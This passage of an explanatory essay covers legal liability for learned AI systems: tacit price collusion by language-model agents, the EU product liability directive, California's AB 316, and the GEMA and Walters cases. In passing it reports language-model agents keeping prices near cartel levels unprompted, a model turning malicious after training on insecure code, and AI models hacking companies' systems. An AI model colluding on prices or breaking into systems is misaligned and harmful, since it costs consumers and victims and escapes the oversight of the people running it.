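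The agents' prices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One version included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents given that version charged less than the others, though still more than competition would allow. Agents without the reminder earned profits close to a cartel's. The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices up partly to avoid starting a price war. People have written a great deal about price wars, so the agents may have picked up the idea through imitation, but the experiment can't separate that from the effects of later training.

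| | Topkins | Learning programs | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the high price | A rule that sellers agreed on and coded | Trial and error for profit | Text prediction and later training, plus a prompt asking for profit |
| Did anyone tell the program to coordinate? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there an agreement between sellers? | Yes | No | No |

American law bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. A shop owner who sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither rule. So customers could pay nearly the cartel price to the sellers in the second and third columns without anyone having broken the law. (If the sellers had agreed to install these programs in order to raise prices, there would be an agreement, and the fact that the programs learned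 the rest would be no defense.)

The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic argument for this rule in 1962. Sellers in a small market can't help noticing each other's prices, and a court can hardly order them to ignore what they know. The argument is weaker for software, because a court could order a company to remove a rival's price from its program's inputs.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposes an outright ban on certain pricing algorithms, such as those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Investigators would read the code or feed the program different prices and watch how it reacts. This would work well for simple learning programs that store their strategies in a table. Although nobody wrote those strategies, anyone with the table can look up which price a program would charge after a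 rival cuts its own. A language model has no such table, but investigators could still test it on invented price histories.

Deciding which reactions to ban is difficult. A program that cuts its price after a rival does might be punishing the rival or just competing. Calvano and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew the competitive price and could force a price cut and watch what followed. In a real market, nobody knows the competitive price exactly. A ban on "collusive" prompts would also miss the harmless-looking prompts that Fish and colleagues used.

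Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German gas stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. The researchers couldn't see which stations had pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. We would expect this if the programs had stopped competing, but the study doesn't show whether the software had learned to do so or followed rules that somebody wrote.

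### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the origin of a product's behavior matter much less. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies first supply on or after December 9, 2026. Products already on the market before then stay under the old rules. The original text had "after 9 December", but in May the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start one day earlier.

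Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. The German parliament scheduled its final vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that parliament passed the law that day and that it was published on October 27. As of December 4, Austria had only a ministry's draft. Austria's delay matters because a directive generally gives people claims against a private company only through national law.

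Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

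That is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about the responsibility gap. If his galloping robot dog injured a child, the family would need to show that the public is entitled to expect a toy not to run into children at that speed, which shouldn't be hard. They wouldn't need to show that anyone could have predicted the galloping.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial loss, so neither the executive who missed a meeting because of a learning elevator nor poster buyers who pay too much would have a claim under it. Companies whose systems an AI model breaks into cannot claim either, because only individuals can.

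#### Changes after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It can't do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update under its control, and it keeps that control as long as it can send updates. The preamble applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms. A company that hosts its own chatbot and changes it every month would struggle to argue that the fault appeared after the chatbot left its control.

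Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and then supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer. Suppose a small company retrains another developer's language model on insecure code, without the developer's involvement, and sells the result. If the retraining creates a new danger that the developer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, the small company would probably count as the manufacturer.

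Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them without working out how much each contributed, and the companies can divide the amount among themselves.

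#### Proving a defect in a network

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides help in stages:

1. If the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence. This can include new documents that the maker has to compile from its records.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
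3. If the maker does comply but the case is still too difficult to prove, for example because of its technical complexity, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of a complex causal link. The victim doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard. This removes a large obstacle, because tracing a single preference in a Leela network took Sandmann and colleagues a whole study, and few injured people could commission one.

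So a victim can win compensation without anyone finding out why the network behaved as it did. This may even give the maker a reason to settle before anyone looks into the cause.

#### What nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer knew. A developer whose model began behaving maliciously after training on insecure code therefore couldn't use this defense just because it was unaware of the published research.

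Cases are harder when nobody had found a fault but somebody could have, as with KataGo's weakness to ring attacks. If a similar weakness in a commercial product injured someone, the victim could argue that the fault had been discoverable, and the manufacturer would answer that no one had thought to look there. The wording favors the victim, since the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone did. Member states can also keep or adopt rules that deny manufacturers this defense for certain products.

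The directive leaves claims based on fault to national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules for AI. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook. But rules for companies don't by themselves compensate anyone, and people who suffer financial loss or discrimination still have to rely on national law.

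### California's ban on blaming the machine

California took a narrower approach. In *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), the California Legislature barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

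The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", so it doesn't matter whether the system's goal is written as a formula or only shows in its behavior. A very simple hand-coded program might fall outside the definition because it may not infer anything, but a defendant would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that a program as simple as a price list had acted on its own.

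When the legislature acted, the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense, but it cited Air Canada as one that had tried. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterward. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

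Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses remain. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

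These exceptions leave defendants a good deal of room. The maker of a delivery robot can't defend itself by saying "the robot decided to do it", but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did, which is the more serious part of Matthias's argument. The plaintiff's burden of proof also stays the same. In a price-fixing case, a seller couldn't blame its program for raising prices, but the buyers would still have to prove that the sellers had agreed to fix them.

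### Copied lyrics and an invented crime

An AI that learned by imitation can cause harm by copying its training text too closely, such as by repeating copyrighted passages, or by making up something that only sounds like that text. Courts have treated these harms differently because defamation law, unlike copyright law, usually requires fault.

GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for the output they ask for. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It held that the models had memorized the lyrics, that this was itself a form of copying, and that OpenAI was responsible for the output.

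The court's reasoning depended on the lyrics being recoverable from the model, so it was irrelevant that nobody at OpenAI had typed the songs into a file for ChatGPT to print. The important content of a learned system is usually hard to read, but in this case anyone can prompt the model and compare its answer with the song.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organization. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist soon established that the story was false.

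The court also found no proof of negligence. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a program that makes up false statements about people. The court treated this as a demand for liability without fault, because it would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. Walters could have asked what an employee knew if one had written the accusation, but because a learned system produced it, he had to show what OpenAI should have done differently in training, testing or warning users. He did not show this.

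Both rulings came from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the court issued it. The new European directive is unlikely to help people like Walters, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation and doesn't count information as a product.

### What makers leave behind

A written rule can prove a design choice directly. Topkins's code followed the agreement, and a lawyer could show a jury the relevant lines. But a written number can mislead, as with the penalty for reports in X's ranking formula. Lawyers then look for a memo that explains why someone chose the number.

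A trained network has no such line of code, but its developers usually leave many other records, including the training data, the reward, test results, employee complaints and the reasons for choosing one version over another. For example, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read Anthropic's reasons for releasing one version of Mythos 5 and not the other.

A rejected version of a network can be especially valuable evidence. In American cases about defective designs, plaintiffs often have to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. This may take an engineer and a prototype when the product is a car, but a network's rejected version may already be on the company's servers. Experts can run it and the released version on the same task and count how often each does harm.

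Saved weights also let investigators repeat the event with one instruction changed, as Anthropic did with the hacking incidents. No one can do that with a human employee. If a system keeps learning while people use it and the company doesn't save copies, that evidence disappears.

Such records can also count against a maker that tried to be careful. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and they helped to prove that the company knew about it. Changes costing about $15 per car would have made the tank much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the smaller award.

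A company might conclude that it is better off not testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a fault that will cause €40 million of harm. A test costs €1 million and would certainly find the fault, which the company could then repair for €5 million. Testing costs €1.5 million on average, including the repair. What the company can expect to pay if it doesn't test depends on the law:

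| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only if it knew of the fault | Nothing | Not testing |
| It pays if the victims can prove that skipping the test was careless, with a 30% chance of success | €1.2 million | Not testing |
| The same, with a 50% chance of success | €2 million | Testing |
| It always pays for the harm | €4 million | Testing |

Liability rules based on what a company knew reward it for not testing its AI. Negligence law corrects this only if victims have a good enough chance of proving that the company should have tested, which is harder when nobody can say what testing a neural network would have found. In principle, liability for defects removes this incentive, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the defect, and testing can only reduce what it owes.

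Testing may also help the company in court if it has records to show jurors. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

The European directive still leaves makers some incentive not to test. A court can order a maker to disclose its evidence and can count a refusal against the maker, but it can't obtain results from a test that nobody ran. Victims then have to rely on the rule for cases that are too difficult to prove, and they still need to show that a defect is likely. But if the law requires a product to log what it does and the product can't, the court presumes a defect, so a maker gains nothing by leaving out the recorder. This works only where another law requires the logs, and according to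 Stanciuc, a recent package of changes weakened the AI Act and delayed a core part of it.
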